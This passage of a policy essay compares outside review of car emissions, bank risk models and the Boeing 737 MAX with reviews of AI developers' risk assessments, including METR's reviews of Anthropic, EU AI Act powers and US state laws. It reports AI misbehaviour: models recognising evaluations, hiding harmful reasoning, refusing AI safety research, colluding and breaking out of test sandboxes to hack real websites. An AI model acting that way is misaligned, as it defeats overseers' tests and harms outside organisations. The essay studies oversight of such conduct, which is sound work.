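The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new American aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Boeing pays the *authorised representatives* who assess whether its designs meet the FAA's requirements. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing by 2016. The delegated work included the plans that covered new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System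 (MCAS).

Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines and their new position affected its stability in some conditions. The software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction, although most of them did not know that MCAS existed.

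Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. According to a 2020 report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this, and no rule required it to.

Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have attracted more scrutiny from the FAA. The company's first assessment therefore helped determine how closely anyone would check the system. In Townsend's audit contract, by contrast, the claim that benefits the company triggers the audit. An AI law that required outside review only for models their developers had classed as dangerous would repeat the flaw in the MCAS review.

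In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessment. The American accident investigator, NTSB (2019), found that the FAA's guidance on pilots' responses did not adequately account for the confusion that several simultaneous alerts can cause. It called for better ways to validate assumptions about how pilots will respond.

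The FAA missed the problem partly because it lacked information. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development but did not submit certification documents on the stronger version. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The office also criticised poor communication during the certification.

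The delegated reviewers were not independent enough to make up for this. In 2016, one of Boeing's authorised representatives raised concerns within the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. House staff found that he did not pass these concerns on to the FAA and that Boeing did not adequately change the design. The House committee was controlled by one party and is not a neutral source, but the inspector general also concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these employees were adequately independent.

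More expertise at the FAA would have helped only if its managers had used it. The House staff describe other cases in which FAA specialists judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and their managers sided with the company. The inspector general found that engineers in the office overseeing Boeing struggled to combine oversight with their certification work. He also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process for the MAX. An audit that checked only whether they had followed procedure could therefore have found no problems with the certification.

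Boeing faced serious consequences only after the deaths. Regulators around the world grounded the plane, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5bn to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and the criminal penalty was $243.6m. Penalties that depend on a crash do little to prevent overconfidence in a first assessment, because a company that sincerely expects no crash will give them little weight.

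### What changed after the 737 MAX

HSToday reports that during recertification, the FAA took back some of the work it had delegated and made its own findings on whether Boeing's design changes complied with the rules. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If so, Boeing affected the re-evaluation of its assumption about pilot reaction times, which had proved wrong in the first assessment.

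In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which included three provisions that each addressed a specific failure in the MAX certification. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots. It gives the FAA the power to approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. It also limits how much work on critical design features the FAA can delegate before it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

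The law also extended federal whistleblower protection to employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers. A Boeing representative had recognised a central danger two years before the first crash, and with such protection could have told an outside reviewer in one phone call what the reviewer might have needed months to find. Protected staff at AI developers could probably do the same, since they may know about worrying results that the system card omits.

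It is less clear whether the new powers have changed Boeing's own assessments. After the law passed, whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee about understaffed FAA offices and a continuing risk of undue pressure on delegated staff. The inspector general has listed two of his 14 recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models. New designs take years to certify, so there are few later assessments to compare with the MAX's. Researchers did not vary the FAA's scrutiny in any of them while keeping everything else the same.

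### Independence, expertise and the share of work checked

The three industries suggest that the share of work a regulator re-examines is a poor guide to what it will find.

| | Cars | Bank risk models | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share re-examined** | 10–15% of manufacturers' tests | 66% of lending in scope | FAA kept 13% of certification by 2016 |
| **What the second look relied on** | EPA's laboratory, with road figures from the manufacturer | ECB-led teams, with the bank's data | Largely Boeing's staff and documents |
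| **What it missed or found late** | Software that recognised the test | Optimistic estimates already in use for years | A false assumption about pilots |
| **Main sanction** | Fines, lost credits, refusal to approve new models | Higher capital requirements | Grounding and a settlement, after two crashes |

The EPA had independent staff and its own equipment, but Volkswagen had programmed its software to recognise the EPA's test. The university researchers tested only a few cars but found more because they used a different method. The ECB's teams depended on the banks' own records, but they could question how the banks had turned those records into estimates. In the FAA's case, many of the people who checked the work had the same employer as the people who had done it, which a different method would not have fixed.

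A reviewer of AI systems could therefore be independent of the developer in one respect and dependent in another. An outside laboratory that uses the developer's questions, scoring and access settings has independent staff but may repeat the developer's mistakes. An expert who works inside the company can see far more but may hesitate to contradict the people who renew her contract. Which weakness matters more depends on the likely error. If a model behaves differently under evaluation, a new test is more useful than access to internal records.

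Reviewers also need expertise that suits the claim they are checking. The EPA can measure fuel economy with standard equipment, so its staff do not need to understand every engine better than the manufacturer does. The ECB needed specialists who could recognise a bad model, and it assembled them from several countries. The FAA needed to know how pilots would behave in a rare emergency, and neither its guidance nor Boeing's assumptions were good enough. Claims that an AI model poses little risk of catastrophe most resemble the FAA case. Hiring more reviewers will help less if the field has no reliable way to test the claim.

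Apart from the study of German banks, the evidence here consists of case histories, which are a biased sample. The Hyundai, Volkswagen and Boeing cases are well known because the companies' assessments were wrong. If another manufacturer reran a doubtful test because it feared a check by the EPA's laboratory, there is probably no public record of it. The cases are good evidence that certain kinds of review can fail, but they cannot show how many errors the prospect of review has prevented.

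The EPA's random tests could help answer that question. The agency chooses some cars at random, so the average gap between its results and the manufacturers' for those cars would be a fair estimate of accuracy across the industry, at least for errors its laboratory can detect. A researcher could compare other manufacturers' average gap before and after the Hyundai and Kia case. If their reports became more accurate just after the penalty, and faster than the earlier trend would predict, a plausible reason would be that they feared the next confirmatory test.

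## Has outside review changed AI developers' own assessments?

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's written arguments about risk between August 2025 and April 2026. Each time, it recorded what Anthropic changed, or promised to change, after hearing its objections. The reviews are therefore good evidence about whether Anthropic corrects its assessments when a reviewer finds faults. They are also a limited test of whether it avoids faults because it expects a review. Anthropic had read METR's criticisms of the first report before it wrote the later ones, so if it was preparing for the next review, it should have avoided the same faults.

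### The pilot report of 2025

The first review concerned *sabotage*, which here means an AI model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic assessed this risk for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use, as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

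Anthropic sent METR a draft of its sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what else the reviewers saw, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below one of its danger thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each item on a checklist of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend.

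One assumption concerned the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading it is an important way to notice when a model is working towards something harmful. But if training penalises a model for writing down harmful reasoning, the model may learn to act on that reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked for details, so Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

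This is the clearest correction in the three reviews. A follow-up question from METR was enough to change a factual statement that other parts of the argument relied on. Anthropic seems to have put too little effort into its original answer, since it found the evidence once asked. The correction also had some effect on practice. Anthropic later described publicly how it had dealt with this pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models, and METR welcomed the steps Anthropic had suggested for future models.

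METR had less success checking whether Anthropic's answers were true. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic let it contact volunteers and other staff privately. But METR completed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew of a problem, a single random interview would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew. METR would need 22 interviews to raise that chance to 90%.

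An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the final version lists 9 and 3. METR calls an issue significant if it makes part of the argument meaningfully uncertain but doesn't overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue would make METR significantly disagree with the conclusion, and it recorded none in any of the three reviews. Anthropic (2025) confirms that it edited the report in response to its reviewers. The fall from 23 issues to 12 slightly understates the changes, because METR also added some new objections.

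METR still thought that Opus 4 might pursue harmful goals without writing about them. It also thought that Anthropic had underestimated *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

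Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR received the draft on 11 February, sent comments on 25 February and got a revised draft on 3 March. METR saw the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two public versions, one for each draft. The first lists 8 significant and 15 minor issues, and the second lists 6 significant and 9 minor issues.

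One of the two significant issues that disappeared was about how a model might acquire dangerous goals. Anthropic had focused mainly on *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. METR objected that such goals could also arise earlier, while a model learns from large amounts of text. After the revision, METR moved from mostly agreeing with Anthropic's claim about its training to agreeing with it. The other issue was that Anthropic had not explained clearly enough which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage.

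METR's most serious objections remained. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios, and METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of them as artificial. In both versions, METR said it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide harmful goals from these tests, one of the four main supports for Anthropic's argument. METR also thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

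A developer can rewrite a weak paragraph within days, but finding out how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test may take months of research. This probably explains much of the pattern. A three-week review can improve the reasoning in an assessment, but the developer has to gather the evidence before the review starts. Expecting a review therefore matters most for the faults that the review itself can't easily correct.

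Anthropic's private answers also changed METR's view of the evidence. Anthropic had run an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had checked these by hand and found them no more worrying than the rest, so METR treated its objection as less serious. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

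METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### A survey of sixteen employees

The third review dealt with the risk that a model automates research so well that technology advances dangerously fast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated this risk "very low" for Opus 4.6 in a section of about five pages. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

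METR already knew about this survey from its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Three of the 16 employees had at first called such a replacement likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted these five, and METR believed that all of them had changed their answers. When METR asked about the survey again for the third review, Anthropic revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that it had decided this person "was clearly answering something different". So only 15 of the 16 had given the reassuring answer, which METR had missed in its earlier review.

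Contacting only the five biased the follow-up. Some employees who gave reassuring answers may also have misunderstood the question, but nobody asked them to reconsider, so the total could only move in one direction. Hyundai allegedly introduced a similar bias by picking the favourable results from its track tests. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations.

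The answer options were also too broad. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have got the same result as if they had all put it at zero. The sample was small too. Even if one in six of Anthropic's researchers thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, since one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

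A better survey would still have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating research. METR replied that a model could speed up AI progress enormously without full automation, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the research direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

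METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based its view of the risk on its own tests and on months of use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Much of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic wrote its assessment. Anthropic's correct conclusion is therefore weak evidence that its method was sound. The same survey could easily have produced the same result for a more dangerous model.

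When METR (2026) announced its review, it still only expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer in the published text and add the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements. The rating would stay the same. METR recommended that people read its review of the original text.

| | Pilot | Opus 4.6 sabotage | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time from start to final review** | 69 days | 21 days | 52 days |
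| **Significant issues, before and after** | 6, then 3 | 8, then 6 | 5, then 4 |
| **Minor issues, before and after** | 17, then 9 | 15, then 9 | 4, then 3 |
| **State of Anthropic's changes** | In the published report | In a revised draft | Expected |
| **METR's view of the conclusion** | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but not on Anthropic's evidence |

### Did later drafts avoid earlier faults?

The total numbers of issues METR found don't show Anthropic's first drafts getting better. METR found 23 in an early version of the pilot, 23 in the first Opus 4.6 draft and 9 in a section of only five pages. But these numbers are a poor measure of accuracy, because METR may have become better at finding faults and more capable models require stronger evidence. A few METR employees had also commented informally on versions before the August 2025 pilot draft, so even that draft was not entirely Anthropic's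 own work.

Two problems from the pilot came up again in the Opus 4.6 report. Evaluation awareness was a significant issue in the pilot, and four months later it was part of METR's main disagreement with the Opus 4.6 report. METR had also complained in the pilot that Anthropic did not explain how complex an act of sabotage would need to be. The first draft of that report had a very similar gap, which Anthropic fixed only after METR pointed it out again.

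The Opus 4.6 report was worse than the pilot in one respect. Anthropic had stated in the pilot that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, but it left this condition out of the later report. The condition matters because a model might have more opportunity for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards. METR asked Anthropic to restore the condition, but it was still missing from the March draft.

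The survey is a less clear case. Anthropic used it in two reports from February, and METR's comments arrived only on 25 February, so the company had little time to learn from them. But the published Risk Report still had the misleading summary on 27 April, two months after METR first said that Anthropic was overstating the survey's results.

Anthropic also overstated some evidence in a report on its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. It published the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April and corrected it three days later. The original text had described one test as covering Anthropic's whole monitoring system, but the test had covered only a key component. Anthropic recorded the change publicly, but a careful author who expected METR to read every claim might have caught the error before publication.

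The Risk Report of August 2026 contains better signs that Anthropic anticipated outside review. METR had urged Anthropic to develop more rigorous tests than a survey of 16 employees. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) describes a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%. A reviewer can examine such scores much more easily than survey responses, but the scores alone don't show what level would be dangerous.

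According to thezvi, Anthropic also volunteered that it had exposed models' chain of thought to a lot of grading pressure, a subject on which METR had needed to press it a year earlier. This suggests that Anthropic had become better at reporting the problem but had not prevented it. The company also raised its rating for misalignment, the successor to the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, even though its arguments supported "very low". METR had criticised it for overconfidence, so the higher rating is consistent with a response to review.

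Other explanations are also plausible. Anthropic's models had become more capable, which is a good reason to raise a risk rating with or without outside review. Its own policy also required it to report changes in its safety practices. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate these causes from the effect of METR's criticism. A simple first step would be to remove the dates and model names from all of Anthropic's first drafts and ask new reviewers to score the reasoning. This would at least show whether the drafts had improved.

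### The August report and the rules for review

No outside review had been requested when the August report appeared, although it was 186 pages long and included a higher rating for misalignment. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July allowed this. It requires an outside review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time.

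A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it helps double the pace of AI progress. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's judgement of whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore also determines whether it has to let anyone check that judgement. Boeing's classification of MCAS similarly determined how closely the FAA scrutinised the system.

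The July threshold covers METR's point that AI could speed up progress without full automation. But Anthropic may have adopted the threshold's wording before METR's review, so the match is only weak evidence that METR influenced it.

The policy would give reviewers more freedom than METR had. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both of METR's 2026 reviews. It vetoed neither, and the only change it obtained was METR's rewording of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Under the July rules, a reviewer may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust has to approve them. These are improvements on paper, but the August report did not test them.

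The policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. METR took 52 days to review the five-page section on automated research, although it spent much of that time in exchanges with Anthropic. One reviewer could hardly examine 186 pages to the same depth in a month. Anthropic allows several reviewers to divide a report, which would help as long as someone reviews every section.

The February report had an error in its sections on chemical and biological weapons, which were affected by the contractor platforms without biological filters. METR did not review those sections, so the error does not count as one that its review failed to catch. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. METR might not have found it even if it had reviewed those sections, since it says it lacks expertise in this field.

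The change in the rating for automated research is less clear. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that it "stays at" low, with less confidence, but Anthropic's February table lists it as "very low". If the August figure is right, this rating also went up. METR's criticism could be one reason, and another could be that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

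### Government testing and the attack on Hugging Face

Government testers usually see a model before its release, when the developer can still change it. Brundage and colleagues reported that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then addressed. The developers thus corrected their systems as well as the documents about them, which is more than METR's reviews achieved.

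METR's work on Opus 4.6 includes one possible example of this. Earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, and Anthropic wrote that the UK AI Security Institute had encountered this especially often in its tests. Opus 4.6 refused much less. METR first objected that Anthropic had not explained the improvement, then dropped the objection after receiving a private explanation. The institute's findings may have prompted the change, but outsiders can't tell from the published text. This is a common problem with government testing, because the tester and the developer share their results privately.

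In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. METR published a brief independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

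These findings matter for first assessments because a developer's conclusions can depend on how it believes a test was set up. If OpenAI had treated each agent as an isolated trial, it would have misread the results. OpenAI published its report on the same day as METR, so the two documents don't show whether METR's work changed OpenAI's account. The investigation also came after the attack, when both companies already knew that something had gone badly wrong. It shows what an outsider can establish with access to records, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would have been more careful if it had expected METR to look.

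According to thezvi, the events at OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own past evaluations. It found 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three incidents in which models hacked real websites. Anthropic had noticed none of this before. No reviewer had asked for the search, and it may well have uncovered more than METR's questions did. A public failure at one company can evidently lead another to check its own work, perhaps because its staff learn what to look for or expect others to start asking.

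### How much weight can these cases bear?

Almost all the detailed evidence comes from one reviewer, METR, and one developer, Anthropic. Anthropic invited METR, decided what to show it and could have stopped it from publishing. A veto would have been hard to hide, because METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the 2026 reports. The larger bias probably comes from developers choosing whether to seek review at all. A developer with a weak assessment can avoid an embarrassing review by never asking for one, which leaves nothing for outsiders to notice. The published cases may therefore come from unusually open companies, or from reports in which those companies had unusual confidence.

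This bias makes corrections look easier to get than they would be from a reluctant developer, which might have refused to investigate the pressure on its model's chain of thought. But even a company that volunteered for scrutiny left out points that METR had already raised, so it is hard to assume that an unwilling company would do better just because it expected another review.

However, METR's reviews had very small consequences. When METR found the evidence for a rating inadequate, Anthropic could keep the rating, and the model was already on sale. The chance of detection was fairly high, but a bad finding meant little more than some embarrassment and extra work. The deterrence condition predicts only a weak effect in that situation, so the lack of clear improvement between drafts is not much evidence that a regulator able to delay a release or impose a fine would be ineffective.

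## Do regulators now have credible powers over AI developers' assessments?

METR could find Anthropic's evidence inadequate with little consequence for the company. But governments can fine a developer or keep its model off the market, and several now have laws or agreements that cover the most capable models. Whether these laws and agreements make careful assessment worthwhile for developers depends on what triggers a review, how much access the reviewer gets, whether the reviewer is skilled enough to find errors, what penalty follows and whether anyone has used the power. As in the deterrence condition, if one of these factors is very weak, it can cancel the effect of the others.

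### The European Union and general-purpose models

The European Commission has the widest powers on paper. The EU's AI Act covers *general-purpose models*, the versatile models behind chatbots and AI agents. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. This duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

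Before that date, the Commission relied on developers to grant access voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about Claude Mythos Preview, but a spokesperson still could not say whether they would lead to access.

The European Commission can now require AI developers to cooperate, and its powers increase in steps. In the Commission's current texts, *Article 91* covers information, *Article 92* testing and *Article 101* fines. Article 93 covers changes to the model or its release.

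| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| **91** | Demand documents and other information | A stated purpose and legal basis |
| **92** | Test the model or appoint outside experts to test it | Insufficient information under Article 91, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| **93** | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For safeguards, serious concerns from an evaluation |
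| **101** | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the provider to reply |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators unusually deep access. They can ask for the source code, the hosting infrastructure and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and can have as much access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider turn off any logging that would track the evaluators, which helps keep their test questions secret.

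The penalties also suit first assessments fairly well. Article 101 covers negligence, so a developer can be fined even if it did not know that its claim was wrong. It also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission. If the AI Office asks a developer to confirm a claim from its system card, the developer risks a fine for confirming a false one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power to demand information as the foundation of the whole system.

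Taking a model off the market could cost a developer more than the fine. Suppose a company has a turnover of $20bn and earns a quarter of it in the EU. The maximum fine is $600m, but losing all its EU sales would cost it about $96m a week, which would exceed the fine after just over six weeks. The July regulation lets the Commission block a model before opening formal proceedings if the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach.

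The Commission generally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years. A developer could therefore still be fined for a careless assessment after it has replaced the model, if the evidence survives.

The trigger is weaker, because none of these articles obliges the Commission to test a set share of models. If fines are capped at 3% of turnover and a misstatement gains a developer 0.5% of turnover, even the maximum fine deters it only when the chance of getting caught is above one in six. If five developers each released three major models a year, and an evaluation found half of all misstatements, the AI Office would have to evaluate more than five of the 15 models every year, and developers would have to expect it to continue.

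### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office first used its power to demand information within a month of gaining it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, independent external evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

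The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations during tests that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. These questions directly concern the companies' own assessments, and a misleading answer could lead to a fine.

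In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information", which are the first step, and was assessing the replies.

It may also face legal obstacles. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Act has exemptions for research, although Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

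This dispute matters beyond the two companies because developers do much of their first assessment before a model goes on sale. If a developer sees a 50% chance that the courts will reject the Commission's reading, its expected penalty for careless internal testing falls by half.

It is hard to tell how skilled the AI Office's evaluators will be. Mätzler notes that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers, and it can call on a scientific panel. But in an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. The groups are campaigning for stronger enforcement, but their request suggests they thought the EU's existing capacity was too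 small.

The European Commission's preference for talking first could also weaken the threat. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical dialogue with developers as a "first tool of choice", with formal powers available when dialogue is not enough. Dialogue can correct an assessment quickly and with few resources. However, a developer that expects a private conversation before any penalty may start with an optimistic claim, as the wealthy Minnesota taxpayers perhaps did. The Commission could avoid this by using dialogue to clarify the rules while still fining developers for careless claims.

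### When a company says its system is not high-risk

Article 80 of the AI Act deals with a different kind of first assessment, the provider's own judgment of whether its system is *high-risk*. The Act imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, including many that employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge borrowers. A provider can exempt a system in one of these fields by concluding that it does not pose a significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

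The European Commission's *Article 80* requires a national authority to evaluate a system's classification itself if it has "sufficient reason" to doubt the provider's conclusion that the system is not high-risk. If the authority disagrees with the provider, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The authority can therefore reopen the claim that saves the provider money, as in Townsend's audit contract.

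The penalty is less convincing. Article 80 provides for fines if the company misclassified the system to avoid the rules or fails to fix the problem in time, but not if it was merely careless and complies when told to. Suppose the high-risk duties cost €2m a year, and an authority overrules a wrong exemption after two years. The company has saved €4m, and it keeps that money unless the authority can prove it meant to avoid the rules or can fine it under another provision.

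Proving purpose might require evidence such as an internal memo in which a lawyer doubted the exemption. A company that fears a fine could therefore protect itself by not seeking legal advice. If the fines also covered negligence, as Article 101 does for general-purpose models, companies would have much less reason to remain deliberately ignorant.

Article 80 will also have little effect soon. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, which reproduces the original Act, gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the EU has since postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, Help Net Security reports. Until then, the duties a provider would avoid by wrongly claiming an exemption do not apply.

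### State laws that rely on the developer's own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The standard is sensible because it covers careless claims as well as lies and allows for honest mistakes.

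Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that SB 53 has no mechanism for independently verifying developers' claims and caps penalties at $1m per violation. She writes for The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. A company with annual revenue of $20bn takes in $1m about every 26 minutes. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $100,000, a thousandth of the $100m that an early launch was worth in the earlier example.

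One dispute from February 2026 concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which on Gallagher's reading of the company's framework required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

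Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised to run new evaluations if performance increased materially. When The Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations still applied, and later said Google had done additional ones. Gallagher is a critic of these companies, and OpenAI may have read its framework in good faith. But no independent body could settle either dispute before the release.

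Making a company's own promises binding also gives it a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. She describes it as much less substantial than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. A company can fully comply with such a document, so an auditor who checks only compliance will have little to report.

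A binding framework with firm thresholds has the opposite problem. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force the company to slow down. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, experience with German banks' risk models suggests that a law could make developers' first assessments less accurate if it burdens those who cross a threshold but provides no outside check on the assessments.

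New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a similar gap. Schwab explains in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that developers must describe how they use outside assessors but do not have to use any. Rigorous and superficial assessments satisfy the law equally well, and the Act gives the state no right to see the findings of either. Developers report serious incidents to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which Schwab says lacks the necessary expertise. The fines are of the same order as California's, at up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

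Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best technical standards. This is a good reason to leave the standards open so that experts can update the tests, but a weaker reason to let the developer alone judge whether it passed.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual audits from 2028. These audits do not depend on a complaint, an incident or an official's suspicion, so developers can be almost certain that they will be audited. This addresses the weak trigger in the EU's law. Developers might also start keeping better records before 2028 to prepare, although it is too early to look for that effect.

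The content of the Illinois audits will matter more than their frequency. If the auditors only check whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer can pass by setting itself easy requirements. If they also examine whether the evidence supports the developer's claims, they could find faults like those METR found in Anthropic's reports. Two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who might do such work.

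### A federal promise without a penalty

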